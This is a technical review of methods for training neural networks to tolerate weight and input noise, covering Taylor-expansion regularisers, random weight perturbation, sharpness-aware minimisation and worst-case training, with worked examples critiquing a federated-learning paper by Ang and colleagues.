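Ang and colleagues replace the expected squared loss with L(w) + σ²|∇L(w)|², where ∇L is the gradient and the second term, the regulariser, comes from a Taylor expansion. This objective can be non-convex even when the exact expected loss is convex.

The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−w)), is a standard loss for a linear classifier, here written for a single example with input 1 and a positive label. Its slope is −s, where s = 1/(1 + exp(w)), and its second derivative is s(1 − s), which is always positive. The exact expected loss is therefore convex for any fixed noise distribution with a finite average. With σ² = 1, the regularised objective is log(1 + exp(−w)) + s², and its second derivative is

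s(1 − s)(1 + 4s − 6s²).

The last factor is negative when s is above 0.860, which means when w is below about −1.82. The values confirm this:

| w | Logistic loss | Squared slope | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6.002 | 0.995 | 6.998 |
| −4 | 4.018 | 0.964 | 4.983 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.776 | 2.903 |

The average of the sums at −6 and −2 is 4.950, which is less than the sum at their midpoint, −4.

At w = −4 the logistic loss is almost a straight line, so the effects of disturbances in opposite directions nearly cancel. Gaussian noise with variance 1 raises the average loss there by only about 0.01, while the regulariser adds 0.96. The mismatch arises mainly because Ang and colleagues derive the squared-gradient term by expanding the squared loss, which gives L² + σ²|∇L|², but then replace L² with L in their final objective. If L² is kept, the logistic example is convex at σ² = 1.

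Without the square, it is convex only for variances up to 0.5 when the input is 1. This limit is inversely proportional to the square of the input, so for an input of 10 it is 0.005.

The regularised objective can also be non-convex for the SVM loss. For a single example with input 1 and a positive label, the squared version of the loss is w²/2 + max(0, 1 − w)²/2. With σ² = 1, the slope of the regularised objective drops from about 5 just below w = 1 to about 3 just above it, so the objective is not convex, because the slope of a convex function never falls as w increases. The accepted manuscript's formula for this loss omits the square on the second term, which makes the regularised objective jump at w = 1, so it is not convex in that case either.

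The convergence proof doesn't account for this because it uses ∇L as the gradient of |∇L|². The correct gradient is 2H∇L, where H is the Hessian. For L(w) = w², the squared gradient is 4w² and its derivative is 8w, but the proof's formula gives 2w. If that formula were right, the regularised gradient would always be (1 + σ²) times the ordinary gradient, so both objectives would have the same minima and the regulariser would not make the network more robust.

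In practice, this kind of non-convexity may do little harm. The regularised logistic objective slopes downwards everywhere, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Wager and colleagues, who approximate noise in logistic regression differently, also note that their regulariser is non-convex although the exact averaged loss is convex. They had no major trouble with local minima. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) criticises the approximation itself because it relies on a divergent Taylor series.

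An objective can be convex even when its regulariser is not. Helmbold and Long study the exact dropout penalty for logistic loss, defined as the expected loss minus the nominal loss. This penalty can be non-convex, but adding it to the nominal loss gives a convex function. The penalty stays below log 2 ≈ 0.69 when only one weight is non-zero, however large that weight is, but it usually increases without limit when two weights grow together.

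No convex function can behave this way, because one that is below 0.69 at (2c, 0) and (0, 2c) must also be below 0.69 at their midpoint, (c, c). A convex regulariser therefore cannot reproduce the effect of this noise, even approximately.

### Sampling when there is no formula

Yang and colleagues are right about the second difficulty they list, computing the expectation. *The sharp, the flat and the shallow* (2019) calls the averaging integral intractable for the losses used in machine learning. For simple losses such as w² + cos(3w), the expectation has a formula. The expected SVM loss under Gaussian noise also has one, which uses the normal distribution. A deep network generally has no such formula, because the disturbance passes through many non-linear steps.

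Training needs only an estimate of the gradient, however. For a sufficiently well-behaved loss, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[L(w + delta)] = E[∇L(w + delta)].

The training program can draw one random delta, compute the gradient of the loss at w + delta, and use it to update w. A single draw may give a poor estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals that gradient.

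Suppose L(w) = w⁴ and delta is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. At w = 1, the gradient 4w³ is evaluated at either 1.5, where it is 13.5, or 0.5, where it is 0.5, so its average is 7. The expected loss is w⁴ + 1.5w² + 0.0625, whose slope at w = 1 is also 7. The gradient without noise is 4, so sampling delta includes the effect of the noise without any regulariser. Averaging 100 independent draws at each step reduces the standard deviation of the gradient estimate to a tenth of its value with one draw.

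Helmbold and Long describe dropout as stochastic gradient descent on the averaged loss. Under some conditions, noise from a radio link can also supply the random draws. Suppose the server keeps an exact copy of w, a device receives w + delta and computes one gradient there, and the server applies that gradient to its exact copy. That gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, and it requires no extra computation. It is no longer exactly unbiased if the device takes several steps, because each later step starts from a point that depends on the earlier ones.

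A non-convex problem remains non-convex even when its gradient estimates are unbiased. The method of Yang and colleagues requires unbiased gradients with bounded variance and suitably shrinking steps. It provably converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but in a non-convex problem that point need not be a global minimum. Another option is to draw a fixed set of disturbances and minimise the average loss over them. That average is convex if L is, but Yang and colleagues note that finding its global minimum may be impractical if L is not.

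The squared loss that Ang and colleagues use can lead to a biased gradient estimate. The gradient of L² is 2L∇L, and the training program usually estimates both L and ∇L from a random batch of examples. Suppose there are two examples, one with loss 0 and gradient 0 and the other with loss 2 and gradient 2. The average loss and average gradient are both 1, so the correct value of 2L∇L is 2. If the program picks one example at random and uses it for both factors, it gets 0 or 8, which average 4. The program can avoid this bias by estimating the two factors from independent batches, with the same delta for both.

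## How a regulariser approximates the average effect of noise

A training program can minimise the average loss by drawing the noise at random, without a formula for that average. An approximate formula is still useful because it shows which networks have a low average loss under noise. The formula comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near w by a polynomial in the disturbance delta.

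### The trace formula

To second order,

L(w + delta) ≈ L(w) + g·delta + ½ deltaᵀH delta,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian at w. If the noise has mean zero, g·delta averages to zero. The last term is half the sum of H_ij delta_i delta_j over all pairs of parameters, and the average of delta_i delta_j is the entry C_ij of the covariance matrix C. The sum of C_ij H_ij over all pairs is the trace of the product CH, so

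E[L(w + delta)] ≈ L(w) + ½ tr(CH).

When the noise has the same variance σ² in every parameter and is uncorrelated between parameters, this becomes L(w) + ½σ² tr H. For L = w₁² + 10w₂², whose Hessian has trace 22, noise with a variance of 0.01 raises the average loss by 0.11 at every w. The formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

Correlation between the noise in different weights affects the average loss when the Hessian has nonzero off-diagonal entries. For example, if L = (w₁ − w₂)² and the noise in each weight has a variance of 0.01, independent noise raises the average loss by 0.02. If both weights always move by the same amount, the loss does not change. If they always move by opposite amounts, the average loss rises by 0.04.

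If the noise has a nonzero mean m, as uncorrected drift in analog memory does, the average loss also contains g·m + ½ mᵀHm. Where the loss is steep, a small mean can raise it more than a large variance does, because g·m is first order in the noise.

*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) follows the usual interpretation of the Hessian's trace at a local minimum, as a measure of the expected change in loss under small random noise of equal variance in every direction. The largest eigenvalue measures the worst-case change.

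### When the higher terms matter

The third-order term vanishes if delta and −delta are equally likely. For a single parameter with Gaussian noise, the fourth-order term is σ⁴/8 times the fourth derivative. If the loss is w⁴, for example, the exact average of (w + delta)⁴ is w⁴ + 6σ²w² + 3σ⁴, and the trace formula omits only 3σ⁴. At w = 1 and σ = 0.1, the omitted term is 0.0003. At σ = 1, the formula gives 7 and the exact answer is 10.

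For the rippled bowl w² + cos(3w), the error is worse than a missing constant. Noise multiplies the ripples by exp(−9σ²/2), which the trace formula approximates by 1 − 9σ²/2:

| σ | Exact factor | Trace formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.011 | −3.5 |

At σ = 1, averaging over the noise almost removes the ripples, while the formula turns them upside down and makes them three and a half times their original height. The expansion works only if the loss is close to quadratic over the distance the noise typically covers.

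The approximation can also fail near a kink. The loss max(0, 1 − w) is flat at w = 1.1, so its gradient and second derivative are zero and the formula predicts no effect. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 often pushes w below 1, and the average loss is 0.153. Many networks contain such kinks because their activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, a).

### Squared error

For squared error, the formula separates into two effects. Let f(w) be the network's output for one example, y the correct output and r = y − f(w) the residual. Expanding the output gives

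f(w + delta) ≈ f + ∇f·delta + ½ deltaᵀH_f delta,

where H_f is the Hessian of the output, not of the loss. The disturbed residual is r − ∇f·delta − ½ deltaᵀH_f delta. Its square, up to second order in delta, is

r² − 2r ∇f·delta + (∇f·delta)² − r deltaᵀH_f delta.

With independent noise of mean zero and variance σ², the average is

r² + σ²|∇f|² − σ² r tr(H_f).

The gradient term, σ²|∇f|², penalises an output that is sensitive to the parameters. The residual term, −σ² r tr(H_f), can have either sign.

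For the network with output w₁w₂x, where x = 1 and y = 1, the output is linear in each weight separately, so tr(H_f) is zero. The approximation is (w₁w₂ − 1)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂²), which differs from the exact average only by the constant σ⁴. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but the penalty is 2σ² at the first and 100.01σ² at the second, so additive noise favours the balanced weights.

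Noise can lower the average loss through the residual term. If f = w² and y = 1, the loss is (w² − 1)². At w = 0 the gradient term is zero, the residual is 1 and tr(H_f) is 2, so the average loss is about 1 − 2σ². This is the local maximum from the earlier example, where disturbances of ±0.5 lowered the loss from 1 to 0.5625. The residual term lowers the loss by 0.5, and the fourth-order term raises it by 0.0625.

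If the network fits an example exactly, r is zero and only the gradient term remains. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses this simplification for a transformer constructed to compute its target exactly. Disturbing that transformer's parameters makes the error nonzero, so the proof also has to bound the output's Hessian.

### Three kinds of noise in a linear model

A linear model, with output w·x, makes it easy to compare kinds of noise, because the averages need no Taylor expansion:

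- Noise of variance σ² on each input changes the output by w·ξ, where ξ is the input noise. The average squared error is r² + σ²|w|².
- Additive noise of variance σ² on each weight changes the output by delta·x. The average is r² + σ²|x|².
- Noise proportional to each weight, with delta_i = w_i ε_i and variance σ² for ε_i, gives r² + σ² times the sum of w_i² x_i².

Input noise adds the standard penalty on large weights, known as weight decay or ridge regression. Additive weight noise contributes σ²|x|² to the average loss, but this term does not depend on w, so training cannot change it and it has no regularising effect. Proportional noise penalises large contributions w_i x_i to the output.

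Suppose x = (2, 1) and y = 4. Both weight vectors below fit this example exactly:

| Weights | Input noise | Additive weight noise | Proportional weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 0.8) | 3.2σ² | 5σ² | 10.88σ² |
| (1, 2) | 5σ² | 5σ² | 8σ² |

Among all exact fits, (1.6, 0.8) has the smallest penalty for input noise. The penalty for proportional noise is smallest at (1, 2), where each weight contributes 2 to the output. Dropout in a linear model is also proportional noise. If it removes each input with probability p, then σ² is p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p = 0.5.

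Additive noise regularises a model that multiplies weights together, such as a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every time step. With one weight and two steps, the network's output is w²x, and independent noise at each step gives an average squared error of r² + 2σ²w²x² + σ⁴x². *An analysis of noise in recurrent neural networks* compares several ways of adding weight noise to such networks and predicts that additive noise at every time step gives the best overall performance.

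### Bishop's argument for dropping second derivatives

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result for input noise from linear models to networks. The expansion is the one above with derivatives taken with respect to the inputs, so it also contains a residual term. Bishop argues against training on the full expression because its second derivatives take a lot of computation and because the residual term has no lower bound, which means training could reduce the objective without improving the network.

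The residual term is small enough to ignore at the minimum. There, a sufficiently flexible network trained on enough data outputs the average target for each input, apart from a correction proportional to the noise variance. The average residual at each input is therefore also proportional to the variance. The residual term multiplies this average by the variance again, so the term is proportional to the variance squared.

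Individual residuals need not be small. If an input has targets 0 and 2 equally often, the best output is 1 and the residuals are −1 and 1. Both multiply the same second derivative, so their contributions cancel. (Bishop's printed formula gives the residual term half its correct coefficient, but this has no effect on the result because the term drops out.)

The remaining term penalises the squared slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. In Bishop's analysis, three procedures are equivalent when the noise is small: training with noisy inputs, training with this penalty, and training normally and then applying a calculated correction to the weights. The equivalence holds for the network that training finds, but away from the minimum, the penalty alone can give the wrong average loss.

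Bishop's argument also works for small parameter noise because, for a given input, tr(H_f) does not depend on the target. The argument still requires a network flexible enough to output the average target for each input.

### Early experiments with weight noise

In *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, Murray and Edwards made the corresponding expansion for noise proportional to each weight. They kept both terms and derived a prediction from each.

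The gradient term favours networks whose output depends evenly on many weights, which should help them tolerate the loss of a few. In the linear example, removing the first weight from (1.6, 0.8) cuts the output from 4 to 0.8, whereas removing either weight from (1, 2) cuts it only to 2. Murray and Edwards expected the residual term to matter early in training, when errors are large. It can then favour weights with a higher current error if they lie in a more promising region.

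They tested these predictions on two tasks, deciding whether a 16 × 16 section of a facial image showed an eye and identifying 26 letters drawn on a 5 × 5 grid. They trained 35 networks at each of five noise levels from 0 to 40%, reducing the noise to 1% as training converged. Networks trained with noise tolerated the random removal of weights better in both tasks. On unseen facial images, the share of correct classifications rose from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% with 40% noise. Training on the letters was also faster with noise of up to about 30%, but became chaotic above that.

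These results support training with noise more than they support the formula. Murray and Edwards say that the expansion is not quantitatively valid at 40% noise, the level that gave the best accuracy on new images.

In An's simulations, weight noise helped only in classification. One possible reason is that additive weight noise does nothing in the linear model under squared error. An's networks were not linear, however, so this can't be the whole explanation.

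In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp used Gaussian weight noise to limit the amount of information in the weights. A weight that tolerates more noise can be described with fewer digits, so they adapted the noise level during training to balance the expected squared error against the amount of information. An engineer preparing a network for a given memory chip cannot choose the noise level this way because the chip determines it.

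### The regulariser of Ang and colleagues

Ang and colleagues start from the average squared loss, E[F(w + delta)²], where F is the loss on one device. Squaring the second-order expansion of F and averaging gives

E[F(w + delta)²] ≈ F² + σ²(|∇F|² + F tr H).

Ang and colleagues expand F only to first order before squaring. This drops the term in F tr H, which is also proportional to σ² and so is in principle no smaller than the gradient term they keep. Their final objective then replaces F² with F, giving F + σ²|∇F|². Both steps are unchanged in the accepted manuscript.

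For F = w² and a noise variance of 0.1, the results are:

| Quantity | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average of F² | 1.63 | 18.43 |
| F² + σ²(\|∇F\|² + F tr H) | 1.60 | 18.40 |
| F² + σ²\|∇F\|² | 1.40 | 17.60 |
| F + σ²\|∇F\|² | 1.40 | 5.60 |

To second order in the noise, σ²|∇F|² is the variance of the loss, and σ²F tr H comes from the rise in its average. Ang and colleagues keep the first term and drop the second, so their regulariser penalises the variance but not the rise in the average.

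Ang and colleagues cite Bishop for this step, but his argument does not apply here. Bishop's residuals can be positive or negative and average to zero at the minimum, whereas they replace the residual with the loss itself. A loss is never negative, and neither is the trace of its Hessian at a minimum, so nothing cancels F tr H unless the fit is perfect.

Replacing F² with F makes the result depend on how the loss is scaled. If a programmer sums the loss over 100 examples instead of averaging it, F grows by a factor of 100 and |∇F|² by 10,000. The penalty becomes 100 times as strong relative to the loss, although the noise has not changed.

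A more basic problem is that the gradient is zero at every smooth minimum, however sharply the loss curves there. Ang and colleagues say that their penalty moves the model into a flat region, but if two minima have the same loss and curvatures of 2 and 200, the penalty is zero at both. The trace formula adds σ² at the first and 100σ² at the second.

Any global minimum of a smooth F is also a global minimum of F + σ²|∇F|², because both terms take their lowest values there, but averaging the loss over real noise can move the minimum. The convex loss exp(w) − w has its minimum at w = 0 and is steeper on the right. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the minimum of the average loss is at w = −0.5, away from the steeper side. The trace formula puts it at −0.41, and the gradient penalty leaves it at 0.

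This applies to each device's own training problem. When devices hold different data, their gradients may not be zero at the minimum of the combined loss, and the penalty can shift that minimum. The penalty then depends on disagreement between devices as well as on noise.

The error in the convergence proof, which uses ∇F instead of 2H∇F as the gradient of |∇F|², appears in both the preprint and an appendix of the accepted manuscript. Followed as printed, the method is ordinary gradient descent with a step 1 + σ² times as long. At (1, 1) on F = w₁² + 10w₂², with σ² = 0.01, the gradients are:

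| Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|
| F alone | (2, 20) |
| F + σ²\|∇F\|², as printed | (2.02, 20.2) |
| F + σ²\|∇F\|², correct | (2.08, 28) |

The correct gradient turns towards the direction of high curvature, while the printed one keeps the original direction. The error also affects the safe step size. For a quadratic loss with a largest curvature of 20 and σ² = 1, the printed condition allows steps below 0.05, but with the correct gradient, training diverges at steps above about 0.0024.

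In simulations with σ² = 1, Ang and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than conventional federated training on the same noisy system. Their code may not have followed the printed formulas, because software that differentiates the objective automatically would have used the correct gradient. Either way, a longer or redirected step could improve accuracy over the few dozen iterations they plot, so the gain is not evidence that training reached a flatter minimum.

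### Computing a curvature penalty

A training program that uses the trace formula directly needs tr H. The full Hessian of a network with 10,000 parameters has 100 million entries, but the program can estimate the trace without storing them. It draws a random vector z whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, then computes zᵀHz. The average of z_i z_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the average of zᵀHz is the trace. For example, if H has 2 and 20 on its diagonal and 5 in the other two places, zᵀHz is 12 or 32 with equal probability, and the average is 22. Each estimate needs only the product Hz, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one gradient.

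*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses such random signs to derive an exact formula for the trace in a network made only of matrix multiplications. Each layer contributes the squared size of the signal entering it times the squared size of the product of all later layers. For two layers with one weight each and an input of 1, the trace is w₁² + w₂², the penalty from the two-weight example.

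Minimising the trace is harder than measuring it, because its gradient involves third derivatives of the loss. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) reduces the work by penalising only the curvature of the last layer in a classifier. Under cross-entropy, the trace for one example is

|φ|² times the sum of p_c(1 − p_c) over the classes,

where φ is the list of values entering the layer and p_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. With two classes at 0.5 each, the sum is 0.5. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02, so a network can lower this trace just by becoming more confident.

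The penalty multiplies the trace by the squared size of the layer's weights. If φ shrinks by a factor of 10 and the weights grow by the same factor, neither the predictions nor the penalty changes. The penalty is also proportional to the average rise in loss when the noise in every weight scales with the overall size of the layer's weights. In the experiments, the penalty has a coefficient of 0.0001, and a cap limits its gradient to 30% of the length of the ordinary gradient. Whenever the cap takes effect, training no longer follows the gradient of one fixed approximation to the average loss.

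A formula for the effect of noise can also be useful after training. *A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability* derives expressions that predict how much the mean squared error rises when weights or inputs deviate from their intended values, and proposes using them to choose between sets of weights.

### Random weight perturbation

Random weight perturbation (RWP) is the sampling method from the previous section and does not use the expansion. It draws a new delta at each step and applies the update to the unperturbed w. Each step computes one gradient, as in ordinary training, and the only extra work is drawing the noise.

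RWP's gradient, averaged over draws, is approximately ∇L + ½σ²∇(tr H), so RWP includes the gradient of the trace without computing third derivatives. It also includes the higher-order terms that the formula omits. For L = w⁴ at w = 1 with disturbances of ±0.5, the ordinary gradient is 4 and the trace term contributes 3. Their sum is the average of 7 found earlier by sampling.

Adding noise to the parameters makes the gradient less accurate at each step. On a quadratic loss, the gradient at w + delta is g + H delta. For w₁² + 10w₂² and σ = 0.1, H delta has standard deviations of 0.2 and 2 in the two directions, and near the minimum it is larger than g. The noise also has no benefit on this loss, because it raises a quadratic loss by the same average amount everywhere. Averaging the gradients at w + delta and w − delta removes H delta, but doubles the computation. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992),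 in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the same drawback for input noise, where training needs many more presentations of the examples to average over the noise.

When noise is proportional to the weight, the program must also differentiate through the scaling. For example, suppose a linear model has x = 1 and y = 1, and noise multiplies w by 1 + ε, where ε has variance 0.1. The average squared error is (1 − w)² + 0.1w², which is smallest at w = 0.91. If the program draws wε and then treats it as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, the average gradient is the same as without noise. Training then settles around w = 1, and the noise has no regularising effect.

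Recent variants draw the noise differently. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes a variant that scales the noise separately for each filter (a group of weights within a layer) according to past gradients. *Uniform Sampling from High-dimensional Spectral Norm Balls* (2026) treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of part of one long list, and draws a random matrix with a limit on how much it can stretch any input. The limit can differ from layer to layer. Neither scheme reproduces independent Gaussian noise of fixed variance, so a designer who knows the hardware will produce that kind of noise would be training for a different average.

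*Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (2025) studies networks whose weights will be rounded. It disturbs the features passed between layers instead of the weights. In a test on the image classifier ResNet-18, disturbing the weights produced larger gradients than disturbing the features. Feature noise may make training steadier, but it does not simulate errors in stored weights.

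### Exact averages for small networks

For some networks, a program can calculate the average without sampling or a Taylor expansion. If a Gaussian value with mean μ and standard deviation s passes through a ReLU, the mean of the result is

μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian and φ now denotes its density. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, use this formula for input noise. They calculate the mean output of the network, approximating the layers after one chosen ReLU layer as linear, and penalise the loss at that mean output. The penalty takes one extra forward pass. In their tests it usually improved robustness by at least as much as adding 3 to 21 noisy copies of the training data.

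Alfadly and colleagues note, however, that for a convex loss, the loss at the mean output is only a lower bound on the mean loss. In a linear model, input noise leaves the mean output at w·x, so this penalty is r² and omits the σ²|w|² term entirely.

A network with a single hidden ReLU unit shows how far the methods can differ for parameter noise. Let the output be v·max(0, wx), with v = w = x = 1, a target of 1 and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each weight. The mean and variance of the hidden value have exact formulas, and from them follows the exact average loss:

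| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.552 |
| Trace formula | 0.500 |
| Loss at the mean output | 0.00002 |
| Mean of 100 random draws | 0.55, give or take 0.1 |

The trace formula is about 9% too low, but at σ = 0.1 it would be almost exact. The loss at the mean output is close to zero because errors above and below the target cancel before they are squared.

The exact calculation does not extend easily to deep networks. In the second hidden layer, noisy weights multiply noisy inputs, so the values entering the ReLU are no longer Gaussian. Units in that layer also share the noise from the layer before, which makes them correlated. A program would have to approximate these distributions at every layer, whereas RWP works the same way at any depth.

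## Training against the worst perturbation in a set

In the worst-case model, training minimises M(w), the largest value of L(w + delta) over the uncertainty set. This is a min-max problem, with a maximisation over delta inside a minimisation over w. Training on the average loss needs only one random draw of delta per step, but training on the maximum requires a new search for the most harmful delta each time w changes.

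### Why the inner maximum is hard to find

If L is convex, so is M, which makes the outer minimisation easy in principle. But computing M at even one w means maximising a convex function, and convexity only helps with minimising. For example, if L(w) = w², w = 0.1 and the disturbance delta lies between −1 and 1, the loss is 1.21 at delta = 1 and 0.81 at delta = −1. Gradient ascent from delta = −0.5 stops at −1, the lower of the two local maxima.

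A convex loss on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so with one weight a program can find the worst perturbation by trying both ends of its interval. A box for 784 weights, however, has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many to check. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of weights.

Finding the worst perturbation in a ball is easier if the loss is quadratic, because the search reduces to one equation in one unknown. It remains hard for other convex losses, such as the sum of absolute errors. If a linear model fits every example exactly, the largest value of this loss over a ball of radius rho is rho times the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding or subtracting each input. For inputs (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), adding gives a length of 0.89 and subtracting gives 1.79, so the largest loss is 1.79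 rho. Each further example doubles the number of sign combinations, and this problem is NP-hard too.

Ang and colleagues also say without proof that their problem is NP-hard, but they attribute this to the noise being unknown. The difficulty would remain even if the designer knew the uncertainty set exactly.

### Why there is usually no saddle point

A saddle point is a pair in which w is the best choice against delta and delta is the worst disturbance for w. If one exists, it doesn't matter whether w or delta is chosen first. Ang and colleagues state in both the preprint and the accepted manuscript that a saddle point always exists because the sets of allowed parameters and disturbances are convex.

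For the loss (w + delta)² with |delta| at most 1, the order in which w and delta are chosen does matter. If w is chosen first, the worst-case loss is (|w| + 1)², which is smallest at w = 0, so the min-max value is 1. If delta is chosen first, setting w = −delta makes the loss 0, so the max-min value is 0. Because the two values differ, there is no saddle point.

The standard minimax theorem requires convex sets and a loss that is convex in w and concave in delta. But L(w + delta) depends only on the sum, so a loss that is convex in w is also convex in delta. When w is unrestricted, a saddle point exists only if the loss stays at its minimum throughout a region with the same shape and size as the uncertainty set. The SVM loss in the accepted manuscript includes a penalty on the squared length of the weights, which rules out any such flat region.

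An algorithm that relied on a saddle point could fail. For example, it might alternate between choosing the best w for the current delta and the worst delta for the current w. Starting from delta = 1, it picks w = −1, then delta = −1, then w = 1, and so on. The worst-case loss is 4 at both values of w, and the algorithm never gets near w = 0.

A sound method finds the worst delta for the current w and takes a small step using the gradient of L at w + delta. By Danskin's theorem, this is exactly the gradient of M if the method has found the worst delta and that delta is unique. At w = 0.5, for example, the worst delta is 1, and the gradient of L at 1.5 is 2 × 1.5 = 3, which is also the slope of (|w| + 1)² at w = 0.5.

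### The worst disturbance to first order

If the disturbance is small, L(w + delta) is approximately L(w) + g·delta, where g is the gradient. On a ball of radius rho, g·delta is largest when delta points along the gradient. This gives

delta = rho g/|g| and M(w) ≈ L(w) + rho|g|.

On a box that lets each weight move by up to rho, every weight moves by the full amount in the direction that raises the loss:

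delta_i = rho × sign(g_i) and M(w) ≈ L(w) + rho × the sum of |g_i|.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) derive both results from one formula for a family of sets. The set at the other extreme from the box limits the sum of the absolute changes to the weights. The worst perturbation in that set changes only the weight with the steepest slope, by the full amount allowed.

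Where the gradient is nonzero, the worst-case loss therefore rises much faster than the average loss, which has no first-order term under zero-mean noise. At a minimum, the gradient is zero, and the leading term of the worst-case increase over a ball of radius rho is ½rho² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The leading term of the average increase is ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian.

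### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues turned the formula for the ball into a training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch of examples at w.
2. Move to w + rho g/|g|.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at that point.
4. Return to w and apply an ordinary update with the gradient from part 3.

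Each step therefore requires two gradient computations instead of one. Foret and colleagues designed SAM to improve accuracy on unseen examples, not to protect against faulty hardware, and found rho = 0.05 to be a good default for improving that accuracy.

For the loss L = (10w₁² + w₂²)/2, the gradient at (w₁, w₂) = (0.1, 1) is (1, 1), which has length 1.414. With rho = 0.1, SAM therefore adds 0.1/1.414 ≈ 0.071 to each weight.

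| Quantity | Point | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal loss | (0.1, 1) | 0.550 |
| Linear estimate, L + rho\|g\| | none | 0.691 |
| Loss at the SAM point | (0.171, 1.071) | 0.719 |
| True maximum over the ball | (0.187, 1.049) | 0.725 |

The true worst perturbation leans further than SAM's towards w₁, where the curvature is higher. SAM's single ascent step doesn't capture this because it uses only the gradient at the starting point, but it still achieves 96% of the largest possible increase in loss. The gradient at the SAM point is (1.71, 1.07). With a learning rate of 0.05, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights to (0.05, 0.95) and SAM moves them to (0.015, 0.946), so SAM shrinks the high-curvature weight w₁ much more.

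The point that SAM's ascent step reaches lies in the ball, so its loss is only a lower bound on the maximum loss over the ball. A guarantee needs an upper bound, or certificate, which requires other methods.

On a non-convex loss, the ascent step can lower the loss. For the loss (w² − 1)² at w = 0.1, the nominal value is 0.980 and the loss rises to the left. With rho = 0.5, the step overshoots the local maximum at w = 0 and lands at w = −0.4, where the loss is 0.706. The largest loss in the ball is 1, at w = 0.

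The approximation also becomes less accurate near a minimum, where the gradient carries little information about the curvature. At (0, 0.1) on the quadratic loss above, the gradient points along w₂, the flatter direction. An ascent step of length 0.1 raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.020, but the maximum within that distance is 0.056, reached by a perturbation almost entirely along w₁.

Foret and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a WideResNet, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with one to five ascent steps per update, pulling delta back into the ball whenever it left. For most of training, one step found nearly the same perturbation as several. By the end, the estimated rise in a batch's error rate was 0.17 with one step and 2.26 with five. These numbers come from separately trained networks, so the difference between them does not measure the error of a single ascent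 step on one network. Both networks had a test error of 2.77%, so a stronger search for the maximum did not improve accuracy. SAM's success on unseen data is therefore poor evidence that it solves the min-max problem.

SAM involves a second approximation. The ascent direction depends on w, so the exact derivative of the loss at the SAM point includes a term with the Hessian, which Foret and colleagues drop to save computation. When they kept the term in one experiment, the test error got worse, and they could not explain why. Dropping it need not be a mistake, because by Danskin's theorem the gradient of the exact maximum contains no such term.

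SAM finds flatter minima in practice. Foret and colleagues estimated that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) developed a closely related method in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. Their starting point was adversarial training, which alters each input slightly to raise the loss and then trains on the altered inputs. Adversarial weight perturbation adds a second attack:

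1. Alter the inputs in the batch to raise the loss at w.
2. Disturb the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the altered inputs.
3. Compute the gradient at the disturbed weights.
4. Remove the disturbance and update w with that gradient.

The disturbance in each layer is limited to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights, so the uncertainty set scales with the network. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, call the method almost identical to SAM, though Wu and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to train networks that resist alterations to unseen inputs.

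### The sampling algorithm of Ang and colleagues

Ang and colleagues replace the inner maximisation with random sampling. They observe that the worst disturbance lies on the surface of the ball, which is correct for a convex loss, and draw one random delta from that surface at each step. Each device then minimises

aF(w + delta) + λ|w − w_t|² + (1 − a)G·(w − w_t),

where F is the device's loss, w_t is the current model, G is a running average of past gradients, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks over time. The middle term, with its constant λ, keeps the new parameters close to the current ones. The device moves part of the way from w_t to the minimum of this expression, and the server averages the results. The technique is called successive convex approximation, because it replaces a difficult problem with a series of convex ones.

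As the steps shrink, G approaches the average gradient over the surface of the ball, so the algorithm minimises the average loss over that surface. It never searches for a harmful disturbance. Ang and colleagues cite sample average approximation as the theory for the sampling, and that theory is a way to estimate expectations.

The difference already appears with one weight. Take the convex loss exp(w) − w and a radius of 1, so that delta is either 1 or −1:

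| Training target | Best w | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the surface | −0.434 | 1.434 | 1.672 |
| Maximum over the ball | −0.161 | 1.474 | 1.474 |

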